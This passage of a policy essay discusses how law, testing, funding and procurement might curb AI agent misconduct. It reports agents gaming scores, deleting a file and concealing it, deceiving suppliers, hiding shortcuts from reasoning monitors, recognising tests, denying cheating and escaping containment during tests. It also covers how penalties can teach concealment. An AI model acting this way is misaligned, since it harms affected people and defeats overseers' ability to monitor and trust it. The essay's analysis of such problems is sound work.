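The board committee may be the most useful layer. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team that executives can ignore is a weak control. A committee of independent directors would at least have heard the same warnings, though it would still have to be willing to delay a product.

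Officials can test some models themselves. According to the consultancy EY, several developers agreed in May 2026 to give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to new models before release. These agreements are voluntary too.

### What a cheating rate can support

Auditors could measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The *reward hacking* test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, does this. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using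 and didn't report it.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Figures like these could be useful evidence in a negligence case. A developer whose model cheats in 60% of runs can't easily argue that cheating is unavoidable when a competitor's model does it in under 1%. The figures are also relevant to Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a model's misbehaviour, since that inference is fair only if careful developers' models misbehave much less often. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.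 Some of the difference probably reflects how new or capable a model is rather than how careful its developer was.

A regulator could also require developers to publish such a rate, or it could investigate any model whose rate exceeds a threshold. Barring the release of models above a threshold would be harder to justify. A 5% limit would allow both Claude models and block Gemini 4 Neon, but it wouldn't correspond to any particular amount of harm, because the rate counts a destroyed file and a harmless shortcut equally if both involve cheating.

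An average rate of cheating can also hide differences that matter to a regulator. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%. So does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model may have one fault that its developer can find and fix, while the second could cheat in almost any situation.

The test may also measure the wrong kind of misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1%, made up price histories to deceive suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated business. Testing whether an agent cheats on its task doesn't necessarily show whether it will cheat other people to do the task well, as the shop's agent did. Some of Gray Swan's other benchmarks come closer to measuring this. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for reward hacking but 30.7% on a test of dark patterns, which are tricks that steer people into choices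 they wouldn't otherwise make.

Small offences may predict larger ones. Cawley (2026) reports this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. This supports using a high cheating rate as a warning, but it doesn't show that a model with a low rate is safe.

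Ruling out rare misconduct takes a very large test. Suppose a law allows an agent to withhold no more than one refund in 10,000. Even if the agent pays every refund in the test, the tester needs about 30,000 refunds to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, because an agent that withholds exactly one in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of paying all 30,000. A test of 25 scenarios can distinguish a model that cheats half the time from one that rarely cheats, but it can't show that a model cheats no more than once in 10,000 times.

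An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A regulator could therefore learn little about a group like the 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in from a certificate based on tests of one agent at a time.

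### Penalties that teach concealment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues had described a similar effect at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they deliberately penalised a model's reasoning, it kept cheating but hid its intent.

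Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a better score. A model penalised for describing a shortcut in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning, and leaving it out lets the model keep whatever the shortcut added to its score.

A law that punishes visible misconduct could have the same effect on a developer. Suppose a statute imposes a fine of $1 million for each deception that a model mentions in its reasoning. The model deceives people 100 times a year and mentions 40 of these cases, so the developer pays $40 million. It has two ways to reduce this:

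- Spend $10 million on better training, which halves both the deceptions and the mentions. The total cost is $30 million.
- Spend $2 million penalising the model for mentioning deceptions, until only 10 mentions remain. The total cost is $12 million, and the model still deceives people 100 times.

The cheaper choice leaves the public no safer and destroys evidence that investigators could have used. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. A manager might ask engineers to reduce the number of flagged cases, and the engineers might use the flags as a training signal. This differs from the problem Ramakrishnan describes, in which a company avoids studies that could embarrass it, because here the company may sincerely believe that its model has improved.

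Lists of forbidden acts have a related weakness. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more after a warning. Such a rule is still well worth having. However, the researchers could measure the remaining cheating only because they examined all 1,518 transcripts individually, and earlier audits of similar tests had reported far less cheating.

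Lawmakers can reduce the danger by basing penalties on evidence that the model doesn't write. For example, bank records show whether customers of the shop got their refunds, whatever the agent's reasoning contains. The law can also be more lenient with companies that report problems than with those that hide them. American pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential safety programme can usually avoid a fine or suspension, because the authorities would rather learn about the mistake than punish it. A similar rule for AI should protect developers who report problems but still require them to compensate victims, or it would become another broad safe harbour.

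### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of behaviour fails if the model can tell it is a test. Developers and outside testers have repeatedly seen frontier models write in their reasoning that a situation is probably a test, and some models behave better when they think so. Training against misconduct can make this worse if the model learns to recognise when someone is checking rather than to behave well everywhere.

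Suppose an agent withholds 1% of refunds in real shops but recognises 90% of test conversations and pays every refund in those. The tester will measure a rate of about 0.1% instead of 1%, and adding more conversations of the same kind won't correct the error. The tester can't rely on asking the model either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

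Regulators met this problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A private regulator might check the shop's agent in a similar way, using test customers or bank records. Such checks are much easier for refunds than for catastrophes, because no regulator can give an agent control of a real power grid to see what happens.

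Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, which allowed prosecutors to charge people with fraud. But an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. A law against deliberately cheating on tests would miss such cases, so legislators who want developers to guard against them would probably need to require it directly, much as the EU's code does.

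### Why imperfect tests are still useful

A regulator can still be better off with imperfect tests than with none. Suppose 10 of 100 agents cheat customers, and five of those 10 pass the test because they recognise it. If the test fails the other five but no honest agents, and the regulator keeps those five off the market, the share of cheating agents falls from 10% to about 5%, a larger reduction than many ordinary safety checks achieve.

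Tests also uncover behaviour that nobody was looking for. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation found agents running on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online. Most published safety data still comes from the developers, according to InternetUA, so outside tests give the public another source.

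Tests and standards do have drawbacks. The agents that escaped this summer did so during tests, so a law that requires more testing should also require better containment. Owners may stop reading complaints once an agent has a certificate. And if passing the test fully protected a developer from lawsuits, customers of the five cheating agents that passed would have nobody to sue.

That last problem is avoidable, because failed and passed tests don't deserve the same legal weight. A model that hides misconduct from testers gets better results than it should, so a bad result is usually credible, while a good one may only mean that the model detected the test. A regulator can reasonably delay a release or demand an explanation after a bad result. A good result should count as evidence of care, but a victim should still be able to rebut it with evidence of what the agent did in practice.

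User reports can provide some of that evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, including 237 about unauthorised access. An AI classifier sorted them and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble, so the collection can't give a failure rate. But it could help a regulator choose which scenarios to test next.

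## What can funders and public buyers require?

Suppose a city wants to buy an AI agent that answers residents' questions about parking fines and collects payment. Appeals reduce what the agent collects, so it might falsely tell people that they can't appeal. The city can guard against this without a new statute by refusing to buy any agent whose developer hasn't tested for such lies, and by writing a right to stop paying into the contract.

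Unlike a prohibition, a condition like this binds only those who want the money, so a developer that dislikes the city's terms can sell to shops instead. But a funder can impose conditions before there is a system to test or anyone to sue. Conditions also need less legal authority, because a public body that can't regulate software companies can usually still decide what it will pay for.

A government's freedom to attach conditions to its money has limits. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled their speech outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, asking a developer to test the agent it is selling is legally much safer for a government than dictating what all the developer's other models may output.

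### Research grants and public computers

The UK's AI Security Institute offers grants of up to £200,000 per project through a £5 million programme, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Recipients must report progress against financial and other measures and attend regular meetings. The institute puts these duties in a funding agreement, so a researcher who ignores them risks losing the rest of the grant.

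Funders use terms like these mainly to check that researchers do the work they promised. They could also use the same agreement to make the work safer, for example by requiring anyone who trains an agent to keep it off the open internet until it has passed certain tests.

Some researchers need computing power more than cash. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects them with computers and data from public bodies and from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. GovExec (2026) reports that it began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. The National Science Foundation has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the programme's operations centre, according to Bruch (2026).

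One of the pilot's priorities was research on safe and trustworthy AI, but choosing projects by subject demands little of the researchers. The operators could also require safety tests and end access for users who don't run them, which is easier than recovering a grant that someone has already spent.

But the programme is too small to affect frontier developers. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts its total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations per second, and says the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators. If all the programme's machines trained a single model at full speed, they would need about ten months to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Conditions on public computing can shape university research, but companies that train frontier models own or rent their computers.

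### Purchasing terms

The General Services Administration's AI clause, which grew out of the executive order on "woke AI", shows how a buyer can enforce its terms. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause has no budget of its own, so the money at stake is the value of each order. If the government cancels a $2 million order because of a breach, the contractor loses the sale and may owe up to $500,000 for removing the system.

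The clause covers only what the government buys. According to Will, it doesn't apply to AI that contractors use internally, unless the contracting officer says otherwise. A company could therefore sell an agency a truthful chatbot while using a dishonest AI agent to chase its debtors.

A public buyer that wanted more safety could refuse to buy from developers that had not hired the outside auditors promised in the White House Accord. But buyers can also ask for less safety. The March draft of the General Services Administration's (GSA) proposed AI contract clause would have let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden vendors' safety policies, as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out. After industry objected, the June draft limited the government's use to the purposes in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI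 Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### Subsidies and prizes

Governments can also pay for alignment research directly. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund that has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund can also provide computing power and expert advice. Its money comes from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from charities, and from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The fund exercises control mainly by choosing projects, and it can't make developers use what the researchers discover. It is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

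Weil recommends prizes as a supplement to liability. A funder pays a prize only for success, so it doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, but the teams bear the risk of failure. Suppose the $6 million research project in the factory example had a one-in-four chance of producing the safer training method. A team with no other way to profit from the method would enter only if the prize were more than $24 million.

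The funder must also define success in advance. If the prize is for passing a test, a team might win with a model that has only learned to recognise the test.

### How grant terms came to govern biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that the experiments could create new diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had no general power to regulate laboratories. Its options included doing nothing, refusing to fund any of the experiments, and judging each project individually (NIH 1976). It chose to write guidelines and made following them a condition of its funding.

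The guidelines are still in force. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), every institution that receives NIH funding for such research must comply, and some experiments need advance approval from both NIH and the institution's biosafety committee.

The condition applies to the whole institution. A professor whose experiment is entirely privately funded must still follow the guidelines if a colleague has an NIH grant for recombinant DNA work, as the University of Oregon tells its researchers. This makes sense because a dangerous microbe can escape no matter who paid for the experiment. The condition also gives universities a strong reason to police experiments that NIH doesn't fund, since NIH can suspend or end its funding after a breach.

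Many other federal agencies and private organisations have chosen to follow the guidelines, according to an NIH notice. But a company without NIH funding could legally ignore them unless some other law applied. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed such a law for research within its borders.

### Pauses on dangerous pathogen research

*Gain-of-function* research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked everyone else doing them to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a review process for the riskiest projects.

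President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and keeps the suspension of borderline projects until agencies have issued guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up a review system. It has several means of enforcement:

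- Researchers must declare in writing whether a project might be dangerous. An independent board reviews the possible cases, and it may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year.
- If funded work turns out to be dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours.
- A violation can cost a researcher or institution its current grants and up to five years' eligibility for new ones.
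- Recipients must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who lie to get its money.

The policy is weaker than the NIH guidelines for privately funded work:

| | Federally funded project | Private project at a federally funded institution | Laboratory with no federal money |
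|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Must comply if the institution has NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Must comply if the institution has NIH money for recombinant DNA research | May comply voluntarily |
| 2014–2017 pause | No new funding | Asked to pause | Asked to pause |
| 2026 policy | No funding for dangerous work | Institution must report the work each year and is encouraged to stop it | Encouraged to adopt similar oversight, or risk losing future eligibility |

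A private laboratory can therefore continue dangerous experiments if no other law forbids them and it never expects to want federal money. According to the policy, only a statute could stop all such research by American organisations.

It also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. Federal money could therefore pay for training a model that designs a more dangerous virus, but not for making the virus.

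The policy replaces lists of covered organisms and experiments with a broader definition based on what the research might cause. According to Infection Control Today (2026), the American Society for Microbiology objects that the definition is too broad and will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Conditions on AI research could do similar damage. For example, a ban on funding models with dangerous hacking skills might stop universities from studying how to defend against such models.

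### Public money and private AI

NIH could govern recombinant DNA research through its grants because much of the early work took place in universities that depended on them. Frontier AI developers do not depend on such grants. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic alone has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, more than 10,000 times the Alignment Project's first round of grants. The leases run for years and the grants were a single round, but no reasonable adjustment for that difference would close the gap.

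Government purchases are larger but still small compared with private sales. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Invezz's *Anthropic to challenge Pentagon supply-chain risk designation in court* (2026). Figures from the research firm Sacra imply that Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in that year, that would have been less than 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue.

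A later dispute tested how much influence that money gives the Pentagon over Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also named the company a "supply-chain risk", so defence contractors had to certify that they didn't use its models in Pentagon work.

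Anthropic still did not give in. By September, its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, by Sacra's figures, and no customer provided more than a tenth of its revenue. The dispute may nonetheless have done harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

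The designation was a more serious threat than the lost contract because it affected what other companies could buy, but it was also easier to challenge in court. Judge Rita Lin ruled it unlawful in August, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that the ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

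### When a public buyer has influence

A buyer with a small share of a developer's sales can still get the developer to change a model if the change costs less than the profit from the sale. Suppose a $200 million government contract would bring a developer $80 million in profit, but the government will sign only if the model stops lying to meet financial targets. If the necessary training costs $40 million, the developer will accept. If it then sells the improved model to everyone, a shop that uses the model will also have an agent that doesn't lie to customers to meet those targets.

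Suppose some private customers prefer the agent that lies, and switching all of them to the honest one would cost the developer another $100 million in profit. The developer would reject a condition that covered every version of its model. If the condition covered only the government's version, the developer might train a separate model for the government and keep selling the lying agent to those customers.

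Public buyers have more influence when they act together, or when they are the main customers for a product, such as software that assesses welfare claims. Their influence also grows when several developers offer similar models, because they can buy from another developer. Early in a product's life, a promised public order may persuade a company to build a safer version that no other customer has asked for.

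Publishing test results could also help. If the city tested five agents and published how often each lied about appeals, shop owners could compare the agents' honesty without paying for their own tests. This might influence developers more than the city's purchase did, as long as owners wanted honest agents and the models didn't recognise the tests.

### Does paying for safety also speed up AI?

The usual argument for subsidising alignment research is about relative speed. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. A subsidy can speed up protective technologies even if the government does nothing to slow down dangerous ones.

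Suppose a dangerous kind of AI system will arrive in 24 months, but a reliable way to align it will take 36. People would then face 12 months of danger. If public funding brought the alignment method forward by a year and changed nothing else, that period would disappear.

The main objection is that alignment research also makes AI systems more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system from people's judgments of its behaviour, partly because of concerns about safety. The technique later helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions, which helped make ChatGPT popular. If the new alignment method similarly attracted investment and brought the dangerous system forward by six months, the period of danger would still shrink from 12 months to six, but it would grow to 15 months if the system came 15 months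 sooner.

Wider use can also cancel out an improvement in each system. Suppose an agent cheats ten customers a year in each of the 1,000 shops that use it, or 10,000 in total. Research halves the rate, and 3,000 shops now trust the agent enough to use it. It then cheats 15,000 customers a year, although each customer is safer than before and the extra shops presumably benefit.

This is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but it does little to justify ending alignment funding altogether. Developers already have a commercial reason to make agents follow instructions, so public money for that work may mostly replace their own. They have less reason to pay for research that finds hidden faults or shows that a product isn't ready to sell. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their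 alignment "may decline as a result". Regulators, courts and public buyers could all use better ways to detect concealment, which would probably add less to sales than better assistants would.

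## Do legal incentives change what companies build?

The factory developer takes a $40 million precaution whenever it expects to save more than that in damages. But real companies may misjudge how dangerous their models are, or worry more about bad publicity than about lawsuits. None of the main chatbot lawsuits appears to have reached a verdict yet, so the best evidence on whether liability works comes from older industries.

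A useful study needs a comparison group. Suppose avoidable injuries in a state's hospitals rise by 12% after the state limits what patients can sue for. The limit may not have caused the increase. But if injuries rise by only 2% in states without a limit, the limit may explain the other ten percentage points, provided injuries would otherwise have risen at the same rate in both groups. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

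### Aircraft owners and hospitals

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Until then, a manufacturer could face a claim over any plane it had built. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes that had passed the age limit with similar planes that hadn't. A plane's chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% once its manufacturer was no longer liable, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes, flew less at night, and wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

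Helland and Tabarrok's study of older planes is good evidence that people take more care when they can't recover their losses from someone else. It shows almost nothing about whether liability makes manufacturers design safer products, because the planes were at least 18 years old. They chose planes that old so that only the owners' behaviour could change. An AI developer can retrain a model it released last month, so the study leaves out the incentive that matters most here, which is the developer's incentive to make its product safer.

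The shop's owner is the nearest equivalent to the pilot, and would have more reason to read complaints if the developer didn't cover every loss. But the effect on shopkeepers would probably be weaker, because a careless pilot may die in a crash, whereas the owner gains $80 from the agent's lie.

Liability can also make a product safer but so expensive that people avoid it. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the small-aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this rise. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, and some people bought home-built planes, which crash more often. The study's design is weaker than Helland and Tabarrok's because a recession and other changes also hurt sales in those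 years. Still, if liability made hosted AI models much more expensive, some businesses would similarly switch to free open-weight models whose safety training anyone can remove.

Studies of medical malpractice come closer to testing whether liability makes the people who cause harm more careful. Between 2003 and 2005, five American states capped injured patients' compensation for pain and other non-financial losses. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found higher rates of preventable injury in hospitals after such caps. In an early draft, which compared the five states with 26 others, the estimated increase was 10% to 15%.

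Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the draft for the online journal Jotwell, found it somewhat surprising that the caps had any effect. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and insurance covers most doctors who lose. Engstrom also pointed out that the data came from hospital billing records, that deaths didn't noticeably increase, and that some other change in health care might explain the result.

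*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by contrast, suggests that some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits doesn't help patients. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but family members treated there can. The study used closures of base hospitals, which moved patients to civilian care, to estimate the effect of this immunity. The immunity appears to cut spending on hospital stays by 5% with no measurable harm to patients. An AI developer might similarly respond to liability with warnings and refusals that protect the company more than the public.

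These studies cover different hospitals and different legal changes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together they moderately support the idea that liability reduces carelessness. If the effect in the five states is real, it is encouraging for AI, because most people whom an agent cheats out of $80 won't sue either.

### Research and new products

Opponents of liability often say that it discourages innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show why it can also encourage innovation. A company is deciding how much research to do on a replacement for its current product. The chance that it succeeds, *x*, depends on its effort, and the most profitable choice is

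*x* = (*bN* − *bO*) + (*rO* − *rN*) × *H*.

Here *bN* and *bO* are the profits from the new and old products before any liability, *rN* and *rO* are the chances that each injures someone, and *H* is what an injury would cost the company on average.

Suppose the new product would earn 0.6 and the old one earns 0.5, in units that keep *x* between 0 and 1. Without liability, *H* is zero and the company chooses a chance of success, *x*, of 10%. Suppose instead that *H* is 1 and the old product has a 20% chance of injuring someone. If the new product's chance of injury is 10%, the company doubles *x* to 20%. If the new product's chance of injury is 30%, the company does no research. Liability therefore favours safer products, and it could increase or reduce the total amount of research.

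Medical implants are the clearest example of harm to innovation. In 1990 Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Other suppliers saw the danger and stopped selling to implant makers.

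Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subjects of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. A shortage of materials is therefore a better explanation than a loss of demand. Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

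The study measured innovation but didn't measure safety. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the benefit of preventing any product failures through the lawsuits.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI. A frontier developer also sells one general-purpose input to thousands of small businesses, and when one of them goes bankrupt, its victims will look for a richer defendant. After many claims, the shop agent's developer might stop supplying small shops instead of making the agent honest. But DuPont didn't design the implants, whereas the developer's training left the agent willing to lie. The study is therefore a better argument against making developers liable for everything their customers build than against making them liable for their models' own misconduct.

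When the company that designed the product is the defendant, the damage to innovation seems to be smaller and temporary. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of lawsuits over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Competitors selling the same type of device cut back about half as much. The companies' patenting didn't slow down, their other products weren't affected, and the rate of new devices recovered within about two years of the lawsuits ending.

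Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also seemed safer, since deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems people reported. This evidence is weaker, because Galasso and Luo couldn't calculate injury rates without knowing how many patients used each device. But the companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, which fits the simple model's prediction.

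One reason for the slowdown is that redesigning a product during a lawsuit may help claimants argue that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise caution. The groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. AI developers replace their models within months, and a developer that delayed an important fix for even one year could expose millions of people to the fault.

From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers send reports of injuries and malfunctions to a database that the public couldn't see, which received 5.8 million reports. The same study found that reports in the public database made lawsuits more likely, but reports in the hidden one did not. Disclosure laws may therefore strengthen liability by helping lawyers find possible cases. California exempts the incident reports it receives under SB 53 from public records requests, which probably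 limits this effect.

Liability on a product's users can also change what its makers develop. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo describe their earlier finding that medical device patents fell by 15% in states that capped damages against doctors. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits presumably paid less for devices that prevented mistakes. By the same logic, shops that had to compensate customers cheated by their AI agents would pay more for honest agents, if they could tell which ones were honest.

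The oldest evidence covers the widest range of industries but has the weakest design. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Viscusi and Moore estimated that average liability costs raised research spending, relative to company size, by 15%, while very high costs reduced it. They had no change in the law to study, so they mainly compared companies with one another, and a company with novel, risky products may spend more on both research and insurance.

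| Case | Safety or innovation? | Result | How well it carries over to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft after 1994 | Safety | Accident risk fell about 13.6% when manufacturers' liability ended | Poorly, because only owners could respond |
| Hospitals after damage caps | Safety | 10% to 15% more avoidable injuries in an early draft | Partly, because most victims don't sue in either case |
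| Military hospitals | Safety and spending | Immunity cut spending by 5% without measurable harm | Partly, as a warning about useless precautions |
| Suppliers to implant makers | Innovation | Implant patents fell 36% relative to other devices | Well for harm caused by a customer's design, less well for a model's own misconduct |
| Lawsuits against device makers | Both | About 40% fewer new devices during lawsuits, and later devices seemed safer | Fairly well, though AI developers release products much faster |
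| Manufacturers, 1980–84 | Innovation | Research spending 15% higher at average liability costs | Only loosely, because it is mainly a correlation |

None of these studies tested whether liability makes a company avoid a catastrophe. Catastrophes are too rare to study by counting them, and a company may respond differently to a harm that would bankrupt it than to a smaller one.

### Chatbots after the lawsuits

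Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after families sued them over users' deaths. Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, less than two months after Megan Garcia's suit. In October 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued.

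These changes deal with the kind of harm in the lawsuits, and Character.AI's second change gave up part of its business. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to them but doesn't prove it. If a company announced safety changes at random times, averaging one a month, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one in the 30 days after any given lawsuit, even if lawsuits had no effect.

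Other pressures arrived at the same time. In the two months before Character.AI restricted teenagers, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it and several other companies, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators prepared a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Parents were also reading about the deaths in newspapers. Publicity can change products too. Galasso and Luo mention their earlier finding that media coverage of CT scanner accidents increased innovation throughout the industry, especially in features that reduced radiation risk.

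Comparing companies that families sued with companies they didn't would help, but it would probably understate the effect of lawsuits because competitors also respond to them, as the device study showed. Better evidence could come from companies' internal emails, which claimants can obtain in court, or from comparing what a company offers in different places. If a chatbot company offered a safeguard only in the states that required it, the law would be the obvious explanation.

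A settlement can also tie product changes directly to the law. In August 2026 Meta settled with attorneys general from across the country over alleged harm to minors, and separately with Texas. The agreements require many changes to Facebook and Instagram and could cost the company about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta may have planned some of these changes anyway, but it is now legally required to make them. That requirement does not guarantee that the changes will make children safer.

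Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company had also struggled to earn revenue, so the bankruptcy can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

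Character.AI plans to keep its service running while it looks for a buyer. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A sale could still make the product safer if the buyer has more money to lose. But if the service closed, some of its users would move to other chatbots, which might be better or worse.

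### Models that companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, and it rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests. Without a comparable result for the shelved model, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the delay helped.

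This is exactly the behaviour that legal incentives are supposed to produce, since a developer found that its model was misaligned and gave up a release. But OpenAI had several possible reasons:

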